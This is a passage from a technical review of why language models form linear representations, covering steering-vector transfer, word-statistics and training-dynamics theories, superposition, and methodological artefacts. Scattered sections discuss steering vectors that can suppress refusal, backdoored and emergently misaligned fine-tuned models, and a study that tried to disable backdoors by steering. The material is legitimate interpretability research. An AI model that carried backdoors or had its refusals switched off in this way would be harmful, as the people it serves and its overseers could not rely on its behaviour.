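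In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems. In one baseline, the average CKA was 0.86 between untrained networks and only 0.61 between trained ones, so similarity between trained models can come partly from their architecture. The 14 smaller models were more similar on problems that most of them failed (0.90) than on problems that most of them solved (0.83), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. If models converged because they represented the world accurately, we would expect them to be more similar on the problems they solved. Each group had only about 200 problems, so the CKA values are hard to interpret without Gröger's correction, but neighbour overlap showed a similar difference.

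*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that convergence between models doesn't establish that they represent a single underlying reality. It suggests that the models may, more modestly, be converging on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their data.

### What a successful transfer proves

A successful transfer shows that one linear map can match two models on ordinary text and carry a working direction from one to the other. This is stronger evidence of shared structure than finding a direction separately in each model, but only if the researchers fitted the map on texts without the behaviour. Bello and colleagues added real chat logs to the texts for their tuned models, and such logs probably include refusals. They report that Oozeer and colleagues fitted their map on the data from which they made the steering vectors.

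Both small-to-large studies also used an unusually favourable pair of models. Gemma 2 2B and 9B share a developer and a tokeniser, and Google trained both to imitate a larger model. Even models from different companies are trained on much of the same web text. We therefore can't tell from a transfer whether two models have similar representations because the world has a certain structure or because they learned from the same pages. Word statistics may be enough to make a transfer work in some cases, since Hollowell's maps between emotion vectors worked even on embedding tables.

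A mapped vector can also change the target model's behaviour without matching the target's own direction. Many different vectors can raise or lower refusal, so a successful transfer shows only that the mapped vector is one of them. Comparing the mapped vector with random vectors matters more for refusal than for a topic, because a random vector is unlikely to make a model write about gardening but might well stop it from refusing. Syed's maps between model families failed this comparison, as random vectors often had similar effects.

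A transferred probe may also read information that the model does not use. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly and applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the part of the activations that best predicted correctness changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of the answers. Such a probe may only detect difficult questions, in which case it would transfer between any two models that tend to get the same questions wrong, even if neither represents its own errors.

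## Explanations from training text and next-word prediction

One family of explanations for linear directions starts with the training text. Two models may share directions because they learned from similar text. Many regularities in text become additive when we take logarithms of probabilities, and a language model's last step works with these logarithms. The explanation works best for properties of words, such as gender or tense, and is harder to extend to behaviours such as refusing a request or deceiving a user.

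### Pairs of words that differ in one concept

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept as something a writer could change while leaving everything else the same. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, while "king" and the French "roi" differ only in language. A model has a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the text so far (its last activation) and a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word. It combines them with the softmax function:

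$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')}}, \qquad \log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

The second equation follows because the denominator is the same for both words and cancels. By Park and colleagues' definition, gender has a linear representation if the differences for all such pairs, including "man" and "woman", point in the same direction.

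Suppose the difference is (3, 0) for king and queen and (2, 0) for man and woman. With a context vector of (2, 1), the log-odds of the female word are 6 and 4. Both depend only on the context's first coordinate, so a linear probe can read from it whether a female word is likely. Steering by adding (1, 0) to the context raises both log-odds. If the differences for language lie along (0, 1), this steering does not affect language. But if they lie along (1, 1), the experimenter has to steer with a vector like (1, −1) to raise the odds of the female word without affecting language. The probe and the steering vector are then different vectors for the same concept.

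Park and colleagues remove this difference by changing how they measure angles. Training doesn't fix the angles, since we could multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix, adjust the context vectors to compensate, and get the same probabilities. This would keep parallel differences between word vectors parallel, but it can change the angle between perpendicular ones. They choose a measure under which concepts that can vary independently of each other are perpendicular, and under this measure the probe and the steering vector coincide.

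"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and translations, using word pairs that differ in each concept. For 26 of the concepts, the difference between the two words' vectors in each pair aligned with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Steering the model towards "female" after "Long live the" made "queen" the most probable next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

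Unrelated concepts were also nearly perpendicular, but so are random vectors. Lee and colleagues point out that the kind of rescaling Park and colleagues use can produce this result even when the concepts can't vary independently. An online critique, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, makes a similar objection.

The freedom to multiply by a matrix is also relevant to whether different models share directions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) also supports linear concepts with a result about what next-word prediction can recover. Real models agree only roughly in their outputs, so these theorems make shared linear structure plausible but don't guarantee it. They also don't explain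 why the differences between word pairs should be parallel.

### Why independent attributes add

The oldest explanation comes from research on word vectors. Suppose "crown" is 8 times as likely to appear near a royal word as near an otherwise similar non-royal word, and "she" is 4 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one. If the two effects are independent, "crown" and "she" are 8 × 4 = 32 times as likely to both appear near "queen" as near "man".

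| Word | "Crown" nearby | "She" nearby | Both nearby | Base-2 logarithm of "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| King | 8 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Queen | 8 | 4 | 32 | 5 |

In logarithms, royalty adds 3 and femaleness adds 2, so king − man + woman gives 3 − 0 + 2 = 5, the value for "queen". The same calculation with the original ratios gives 8 − 1 + 4 = 11, far from the ratio of 32 for "queen". *Analogies Explained* (2019) used logarithms of this kind to prove when word analogies should hold, with explicit terms for the error.

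Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, turn the idea into a model of a whole vocabulary. Each word is a list of $d$ yes-or-no attributes, and each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently. If $M(i,j)$ is how much more often words $i$ and $j$ occur together than chance predicts, then

$$M(i,j) = \prod_{k=1}^{d} P^{(k)}(a_{ik}, a_{jk}), \qquad \log M(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \log P^{(k)}(a_{ik}, a_{jk}),$$

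where $a_{ik}$ is attribute $k$ of word $i$ and $P^{(k)}$ is that attribute's contribution. Changing one attribute of word $i$ changes one term of the sum, by an amount that depends only on the neighbour $j$. The full list of logarithms for "king" therefore changes into the list for "queen" by exactly the same vector that changes "man" into "woman". The table $\log M$ also needs at most $d + 1$ dimensions, so short word vectors can preserve these relations.

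On Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, vectors built from $\log M$ solved more analogies than vectors built from $M$, as the model predicts. The analogies still held when Korchinski and colleagues deleted every direct co-occurrence of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen". This also fits the model, in which 8 attributes give 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 entries. Only 256 of those entries link a word to its partner, so the gender direction comes mostly from how "king" and "queen" relate to all the other words.

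The model doesn't account for context, words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes that form hierarchies. But it suggests how Gemma's embedding tables could contain much of the geometry of emotions before any layer runs.

### Matching odds and gradient descent

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, extend the reasoning to next-word prediction. In their model of text, a context fixes the values of some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The values of all the concepts together determine the next word. Jiang and colleagues assume that concepts are binary, that each combination of values has its own word, and that only the fixed concepts affect the prediction. They also let the language model assign any vector to any context, so the proof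 does not depend on its layers.

Let $\Delta_c$ be the difference between the female and male word vectors for pair $c$, such as king and queen. Suppose the log-odds of "female" have the same value $r$ for every pair and every context that leaves gender open, and that the model has learned this. Then

$$\lambda(x)\cdot\Delta_c = r \quad \text{for all such } x \text{ and } c.$$

If two difference vectors have the same dot product with all these context vectors, they can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of them. Apart from those directions, the differences are identical, so gender has a single direction.

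Independent concepts meet this condition, but concepts in real text often don't. If a body of text mentions four kings for every queen but equal numbers of men and women, the base-2 log-odds of the female word are −2 for king and queen and 0 for man and woman. Jiang and colleagues prove that for such dependent concepts, the differences still lie in a space of few dimensions, though not necessarily along one line.

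Their other argument doesn't need matching odds. After "She is the", a model should give "king" a probability close to zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so training can always reduce the error a little more by making $\lambda(x)\cdot\Delta_c$ larger. Suppose the context vectors are (2, 1) when the text settles on "female" and (−2, 1) when it settles on "male", and the difference for some word pair is $(a, b)$. In a simplified form, the error is

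$$e^{-(2a+b)} + e^{-2a+b} = e^{-2a}\,(e^{b} + e^{-b}).$$

Gradient descent, the usual training method, increases $a$ without limit and shrinks $b$ towards zero, whatever their starting values. The difference between king and queen therefore ends up pointing in the same direction as the difference between man and woman, (1, 0). If training also adjusts the context vectors, the difference between them comes to point in that direction too, provided that all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly meet that condition.

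The proof covers only this simplified part of training, so Jiang and colleagues also ran simulations, training small models on data with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them. Vector differences for the same concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more, even though the data were not built to satisfy the matching-odds condition. In Llama 2 7B, they compared the same passages in French and Spanish. The difference between the context vectors aligned better with the French–Spanish word difference than with unrelated concepts, though less closely than in the simulations.

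Both arguments, like Park and colleagues' definition, apply only to the last layer, where softmax acts directly on the activation. Lee and colleagues warn against using these arguments to justify linear methods at other layers. Most of the experiments on refusal, emotion and personas used intermediate layers, where directions for sentiment often work best.

### A truth direction from neighbouring statements

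A linear representation of truth is harder to explain than one of gender, because no particular word marks a statement as true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to occur near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

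As evidence, they counted labelled events in 2,913 news articles. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "certain-false", and two events from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as chance would predict. But labels of this type normally mark events that an article presents as not having happened, as in "the company did not sign the deal", and such a sentence can be true. The count therefore shows that denials cluster within articles, but not that false statements do.

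The researchers then built the proposed pattern into artificial data. Each example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing which case applies saves the model

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

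bits on average when it predicts the last token. This is 1 bit at $\rho = 0.5$ but only 0.08 at $\rho = 0.99$, the value in the main experiments, so the incentive to represent truth was small.

The simplest model had one attention layer followed by normalisation, which rescales every vector to a standard length. Once the model has memorised the facts, the layer in effect retrieves the correct attribute for the first subject and subtracts the attribute in the text. If the two match, they cancel. Suppose a true pair leaves the vector (1, 0, 0) and two false pairs leave (1, 2, −2) and (1, −2, 2). The first coordinate is the same for every pair. The true vector lies halfway between the false ones, so no direction separates it from both. But the false vectors have length 3, so rescaling them to length 1 gives (0.33, 0.67, −0.67) and (0.33, −0.67, 0.67) and leaves the true one unchanged. The first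 coordinate now separates true from false. Rescaling also shrinks the scores for the next attribute after a false pair, which makes the model less confident in the correct answer.

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of such a model on 512 subjects, it memorised the facts within 1,000 batches and at first predicted the correct attribute even after a false pair. A linear truth direction appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, after about a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to lower its confidence after a false statement. The direction took longer to appear with $\rho = 0.999$ and never appeared without false examples. Models with two to nine layers, trained on simple English sentences, also memorised first and separated true from false later. The researchers had paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, so these experiments show that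 co-occurrence is enough to produce a truth direction, but not that it does so in ordinary models.

Tests on ordinary models support part of the account. In Llama 3 8B, putting two false sentences before a factual one, rather than two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.6 times less probable. Steering along the truth direction tended to raise the probability again. The researchers also used a probe on training snapshots of Pythia 6.9B to detect whether the preceding statements were true.

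| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Memorisation begins with a jump and the truth signal grows more slowly, but the two overlap instead of forming separate stages. In Pythia, the signal built up gradually over many layers, and normalisation did not seem to create it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore present their circuit as one possible mechanism.

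In the small model, a statement counts as "true" if its attribute usually follows its subject in the training data, so a popular misconception would also count as true. A falsehood makes the model's predictions less certain but doesn't make false answers more likely than true ones, so the model doesn't explain why Gemma's truth direction reversed in long conversations.

### Base models, frequent facts and larger models

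If directions come from training text, base models should already contain them. Many directions do appear in base models, including the persona axis in Gemma and Llama. *Beyond the Black Box* also describes probing experiments in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in pretraining. This is weak evidence that the directions come from text, though, because base models should contain them under any explanation based on pretraining.

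A more specific prediction is that relations should be more linear the more often they appear in the training text. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B by Merullo and colleagues, which found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for those whose terms rarely do, such as companies and their chief executives. This finding fits an explanation from word statistics well, although the models may also have learned fewer of the rare facts.

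Directions may also become more general in larger models, because larger models may be better able to learn variables that separate facts share. In the truth experiments, models learned the separate facts first and the shared variable later, and the shared variable improved prediction only slightly. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied 25 pretrained models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They took the difference in means between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, and tested it on 67 other datasets, each about one kind of error. A test counted as a success if accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels, and by at least 5 percentage points. The success rate rose from 13.4% in the smallest model, Pythia 14M, to 94.0% in the largest, Qwen 3 14B.

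They also built each direction from a single kind of error, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, and tested it on 40 datasets. The success rate ranged from 7.8% in Pythia 14M to 94.4% in Llama 3.1 8B, and model size explained 59% of the variation between models. Excluding tests on the kind of error a direction was built from lowered the success rate by only 2.2 percentage points on average, so the directions had captured something common to many kinds of error.

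Ungrammatical sentences also tend to be improbable, so the direction might have reflected probability instead. To check, Li and Kim built directions from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. In the Llama models, directions built from English sentences worked almost as well in other languages as directions built from those languages, but they did much worse in OLMo 7B and Qwen 3 4B.

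These success rates measure how widely a direction works, not how accurately. In five of the best models, average accuracy on English was only about 67%, where chance is 50%. Li and Kim used only the last layer, so small models may have more general directions in other layers. They mention Ravfogel's hypothesis as a possible explanation but don't know whether grammatical errors cluster in training text as falsehoods supposedly do. Researchers could check this by counting errors in the public training data for Pythia and OLMo. Until they do, the trend with size fits an explanation from co-occurrence but doesn't favour it over others.

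### Lying is not a property of words

The main objection to these explanations is that a model's own conduct is not an attribute of words. Whether "I don't know" is honest or a lie depends on the conversation, whereas "queen" is female wherever it appears. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) raises a version of this problem against Park and colleagues' definition, which needs pairs of single tokens, and truthfulness has no such pair. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park et al., extends the definition to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal", and tests it on more than 900 of them, but these are still categories of words.

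The usual reply is that text describes people who behave in these ways. A con man in a novel might lie to his landlady, invent a second story to protect the first and leave before the rent is due. A model that has inferred that he is dishonest can predict all of this better, although no single word expresses his dishonesty. Ravfogel and colleagues connect their hypothesis to this view, in which models learn to represent different kinds of writers, some truthful and some not. Their experiments show that a model can learn to distinguish the two without any cues from vocabulary or style. A conversation with a user is also text, and the assistant is one of its characters, so the model could use the same representation for its own replies.

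This is a good reason to expect a model to represent dishonesty in characters, but the evidence is mixed on whether the model's own behaviour depends on that representation. The desperation vector, built from stories about characters, changed Claude's behaviour, whereas vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed only how models described themselves.

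## Explanations from architecture, limited space and gradient descent

Text statistics can explain why a model would represent a character's dishonesty, but not why it would do so along a direction in its middle layers, far from the softmax. Other explanations start from the transformer's architecture, the limited number of dimensions it can store information in, or the way gradient descent changes a network. A sceptical explanation is that the researchers' methods create some of the directions.

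### Neurons write fixed vectors

The component of a transformer layer that transforms each token's vector separately is called an MLP, and it contains thousands of neurons. A neuron reads the residual stream, computes a single number from it, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector back to the stream. If neuron $i$ computes the number $a_i(h)$ and its vector is $w_i$, the MLP changes the activation $h$ to

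$$h' = h + a_1(h)\,w_1 + a_2(h)\,w_2 + \dots + a_n(h)\,w_n.$$

Each neuron's vector is set during training and is the same for every text. A neuron with the vector (3, 4, 0) can add only multiples of it, such as (1.5, 2, 0) or (6, 8, 0). In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore describe a neuron as a context-dependent steering vector. They report that neurons' own vectors steer open models about as well as trained methods do.

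*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), the companion study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" in two unrelated settings, a prompt about John the Ripper (a program that cracks passwords) and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The study also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Without this consistency, a direction would be unlikely to work over a range of layers.

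The architecture alone can't explain why a complex behaviour would have a single direction. It makes each neuron write along one line, but different neurons can write along different lines. A model could refuse 500 kinds of request using 500 neurons with unrelated output vectors, and it would then have no general refusal direction.

Neurons may also help to explain the directions that appear after fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base version. Some of these models had backdoors (behaviours that a particular cue triggers), and others showed emergent misalignment. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. If the vectors $w_i$ stay almost the same and only the numbers change, by $\Delta a_i$, then the activation shifts by

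$$\Delta h = \Delta a_1\,w_1 + \Delta a_2\,w_2 + \dots + \Delta a_n\,w_n,$$

which is a combination of vectors that the model already had. This fits OpenAI's account of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning strengthens a character from the pretraining text.

### Why limited space favours linear codes

Superposition lets a network store more features than it has dimensions. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, projecting onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A neuron that sets negative values to zero then gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. But if the first two features are both present at strength 1, their vectors sum to (0.5, 0.87), and projecting onto either of their directions gives 0.5 instead of 1. This error is called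 interference, and superposition works only if few features are present at the same time.

A nonlinear code could save even more space, but it would be harder for later layers to read. A neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a linear feature in one step but would need more than one for a nonlinear feature. Elhage and colleagues made this argument in 2022, in a passage that Garg and colleagues quote.

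Nonlinear codes are also more sensitive to interference. The recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied stored a symbol's position as the length of its vector. For example, if a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and each symbol's vector is a tenth as long as the one before, the sequence a, b, b is stored as (1, 0.11). Suppose an unrelated feature adds 0.02 to the first coordinate. The network reads a and subtracts it, leaving (0.02, 0.11), then reads b and subtracts 0.1, leaving (0.02, 0.01). The first coordinate is now larger, so the network wrongly reads the last symbol as a. If each symbol at each position had its own direction and a length of 1, the same 0.02 would change a reading by at most 2%. Interference of this size is realistic, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by nearly as much.

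The compact code therefore uses fewer dimensions but needs precision, which superposition reduces. This is a good reason to expect linear codes in a network that stores many things at once. It is also consistent with the recurrent networks' use of the compact code, since their task gave them little else to store.

### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a linear code needs. Suppose there are $m$ possible features, at most $k$ of them are present in any one text, and a probe has to recover each feature's strength to within a small error $\varepsilon$. Leaving out constants that depend on $\varepsilon$, the number of dimensions $d$ is

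$$\text{any method of reading: } d \sim k\log\frac{m}{k}, \qquad \text{linear reading: } d \sim k^2\log m.$$

The proven lower limit for linear reading is slightly smaller, $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$.

The square arises because interference adds up across features. If each of the $k$ features present disturbs a reading by at most $\varepsilon/k$, the total error stays within $\varepsilon$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions have cosine similarities of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ must be at least about $(k/\varepsilon)^2$. The logarithm appears because, among many features, some pairs of directions will be unusually close.

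Increasing the number of possible features $m$ from a million to a trillion doubles $\log m$, so it only doubles the number of dimensions needed. Doubling the number of features present at once roughly quadruples the number of dimensions needed. The number of dimensions therefore limits how many concepts a model can use at once much more than how many it can represent in total. Giving the probe an offset and a threshold, as a neuron has, doesn't reduce the number of dimensions needed by much.

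These limits cover the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. With ten equally strong features present in 4,096 dimensions, interference of 0.016 from each could add up to 0.16, but with random signs the total would typically be about 0.05. Real models may therefore need fewer dimensions than the formula suggests. The result answers one objection to the linear representation hypothesis by showing that linear storage has room for a very large number of features, but it doesn't show that models store behaviours this way.

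Superposition also creates unwanted connections between features in the model's weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study these connections, which are useless or harmful and arise because the features share a low-dimensional residual stream. Two features that never occur together in ordinary text can still have a strong unwanted connection, since training doesn't push the model to remove it. Steering can activate such features together, which may be one source of its side effects.

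### Do networks need superposition?

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. That evidence came largely from neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata trained improved versions of this kind of model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found the neurons understandable at every size. Small networks had one neuron for cars in general, where larger networks had several for particular kinds of car, and they didn't mix unrelated things. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen 3 32B have one main function, counting positive and negative values separately. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

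Other studies also find neurons easier to use than many researchers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the values in one part of a Qwen model at each step, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

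But even if every neuron had a single function, the neurons' vectors would still share the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons and a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions, so most of these vectors can't be perpendicular to one another. Cammarata's evidence therefore weakens the case for superposition among neurons much more than the case for superposition in the stream, where researchers find most behavioural directions.

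### How training aligns a concept's directions

An explanation based on space still doesn't say why a concept should have the same direction in different contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived an exact answer for a very simple network. Its inputs vary in shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Let $u_{\text{red}}$ be the average activation for red squares minus that for red circles, and let $u_{\text{blue}}$ be the same difference for blue shapes. The alignment score is their cosine similarity:

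$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}}\cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\lVert u_{\text{red}}\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}.$$

A score of 1 means shape has the same direction in both colours, which is Park and colleagues' condition for a linear representation. A score of −1 means the direction reverses. If we replace shape with refusal and colour with language, $\alpha$ compares the refusal directions in, say, English and German.

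The score determines how well a probe transfers. Suppose a probe trained on blue shapes finds the ideal direction, so that its boundary lies two standard deviations from each blue average and it misclassifies 2.3% of blue shapes. A probe trained on red shapes would misclassify about 9% of blue ones at $\alpha = 0.67$, and 50% at $\alpha = 0$.

Yang and colleagues divide every average into parts. With $s = \pm 1$ for shape and $c = \pm 1$ for colour,

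$$r(s,c) = r_0 + s\,r_S + c\,r_C + sc\,r_{SC}.$$

The signal, $r_S$, is the part of shape's effect that doesn't depend on colour, and the interaction, $r_{SC}$, is the part that reverses when the colour changes. If $r_S = (1, 0)$ and $r_{SC} = (0, 0.5)$, the shape direction is (2, 1) for red and (2, −1) for blue, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The ratio of the interaction's squared length to the signal's, $\nu = \lVert r_{SC}\rVert^2 / \lVert r_S\rVert^2$, is 0.25 here. In general, $\alpha = (1-\nu)/(1+\nu)$.

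The truth direction in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B is a real example. It mostly reverses in negated statements, so the interaction between truth and negation is stronger there than the signal for truth.

### The alignment at the end of training

Let $\nu_x$ be this ratio in the network's inputs and $\nu_y$ the ratio in its targets, the outputs that it has to learn. For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions, the alignment at the end of training is

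$$\alpha = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

With $\nu_x = 0.25$ and $\nu_y = 0.16$, the square root is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67. The network's alignment is therefore between that of the inputs alone (0.60) and that of the targets (0.72). If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, $\alpha$ is exactly 1. Jiang and colleagues' proof that gradient descent aligns directions perfectly covers a similar ideal case.

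The result follows from how quickly each part grows. If $\lambda$ is the strength of one part in the hidden layer, and $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ are its strengths in the inputs and targets, then

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,\lambda_x\lambda_y\,\lambda}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2},$$

where a larger $\gamma$ means a weaker penalty on large output weights. While $\lambda$ is tiny, the denominator is close to 1 and growth is exponential. In the example, the interaction's growth rate is $\nu_x\nu_y = 0.04$ times the signal's. If both start equally small, then by the time the signal has grown 148-fold, the interaction has grown only 1.22-fold, and $\alpha$ has risen from 0 to 0.98.

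Later, $\gamma\lambda$ is large and the right-hand side is roughly $2\lambda_x\lambda_y/(\gamma\lambda)$. Each part then grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\lambda_x\lambda_y\,t}$, so the interaction slowly strengthens relative to the signal, until it is $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$ times as strong. Alignment therefore rises to a peak and then falls to 0.67.

The size of the starting weights affects how high alignment peaks but not its final value. Smaller starting weights lengthen the exponential phase and raise the peak towards 1. When they are extremely small, alignment stays almost perfect for so long that anyone who stopped training at an ordinary point would think it permanent. With very large starting weights, alignment hardly rises above its final value.

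Depth brings the network closer to its targets. With $L$ hidden layers, the final ratio in the last one is

$$\nu = \nu_x^{\,1/(L+1)}\;\nu_y^{\,L/(L+1)}.$$

In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.67 with one hidden layer, 0.70 with three and 0.71 with nine, and it can't exceed 0.72. Adding layers raises $\alpha$ only because the targets are better aligned than the inputs. If the targets were worse aligned, adding layers would lower it.

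### Nonlinear functions and tests in real models

Neurons in real networks apply a nonlinear function to their weighted sums, and Yang and colleagues extended the theory to very wide networks with one nonlinear layer. For the two types of function they analysed, applying the function never strengthens alignment and usually weakens it. In a linear network, targets without any interaction guarantee perfect final alignment. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, they do so only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the signal. If the interaction is far stronger, the directions can end up almost opposite. Alignment in ReLU networks thus depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may suit next-word prediction, whose targets are noisy because many different words can follow the same text.

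Several predictions held in small image networks trained on pictures of cubes and spheres. Across 20 runs per setting, peak alignment was lower with larger starting weights, and final alignment was higher in deeper networks and in later layers.

The tests in large models are less direct. In the image model DINOv3, alignment also increased through the layers. Yang and colleagues then removed the nonlinear function from one MLP at a time, which improved or preserved the alignment of shape directions at every layer. They did the same in the last layer of Gemma 4 E2B, using 80 word pairs, such as "water" and "agua", for each of 18 language pairs. The average cosine similarity between word differences rose from 0.207 to 0.242, and the accuracy of probes on new words rose from 94.4% to 95.3%. Similarity increased for all 18 language pairs, but the gains were small. The modified model was compared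 only with the unmodified one, so other changes to the last MLP might have had the same effect.

The Gemma figures also show how a difference in means can work when individual differences are only weakly aligned. A similarity of 0.207 is far from 1, but it compares single pairs of words, each with its own peculiarities, while $\alpha$ in the theory compares averages. If the peculiarities are unrelated, the average of 40 differences has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the direction they share.

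The network that Yang and colleagues solved is very different from a language model. It has no attention and two independent yes-or-no concepts, with every combination of the two equally common. The equations also assume that the output weights are always ideal for the current hidden layer, though simulations without this assumption behaved similarly. The theory doesn't cover networks that are both deep and nonlinear, which includes every language model. We don't know $\nu_x$ or $\nu_y$ for a behaviour like refusal, so we can't yet use the formula to make a numerical prediction. The theory is most useful for its qualitative result that directions can agree well between contexts without agreeing perfectly, and that the amount of agreement can change during training. Researchers could test this by comparing refusal directions in two languages at successive training snapshots.

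### Could the method create the direction?

A more deflationary explanation is that researchers would report many such directions even if models had no particular tendency to form them. A difference in means always yields a vector, and in a space with many dimensions that vector can separate its own examples very well. Suppose someone divides 200 texts into two equal groups at random, and the activations vary independently in 4,096 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1. Chance differences between the two means then add up to a vector of length

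$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 4096}{100}} \approx 9,$$

so the groups lie about nine standard deviations apart along it, although the labels are meaningless. Real activations vary along far fewer dimensions. With 100 effective dimensions, the gap would be about 1.4. Testing on new texts removes this illusion, and so does comparing the result with shuffled labels, as Li and Kim did for grammaticality. Neither control helps if the two sets of texts also differ in something else, such as their wording. That requires matched texts.

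Fine-tuning can create a similar illusion if it shifts nearly all activations in the same way, regardless of what the training data contain. This may have happened in Syed's experiment. Researchers can control for it by fine-tuning a second model on good answers in the same subject. Vetter and colleagues did this, and some of the features that distinguished their two models did cause misalignment, so a uniform shift can't explain that result.

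Published results may also be better than typical ones. An experimenter can usually choose the layer, the token and the steering strength, and if 20 independent attempts each have a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will succeed. Researchers probably publish failed searches less often than successful ones, although it's hard to know how much less often. One exception is *Ghost Hunt*, in which Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction from a published probe method worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

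Researchers can limit this kind of selection by preregistering their studies, as Hollowell did in a study of emotions, or by choosing a long list of behaviours or models in advance and reporting every result, as the broad steering studies did. The broad studies found many failures, which suggests that the smaller ones give too favourable a picture. But selection can't easily explain results like those for the pain direction, which repeatedly changed a behaviour in new models when random vectors of equal length did not.

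### What each explanation predicts about larger models

| Explanation | Prediction for larger models |
|---|---|
| Neurons write fixed vectors | No change, because the design is the same at every size |
| Superposition | Less interference, unless the number of features present at once grows too quickly |
| Training dynamics | In deeper models, directions match the targets more closely |
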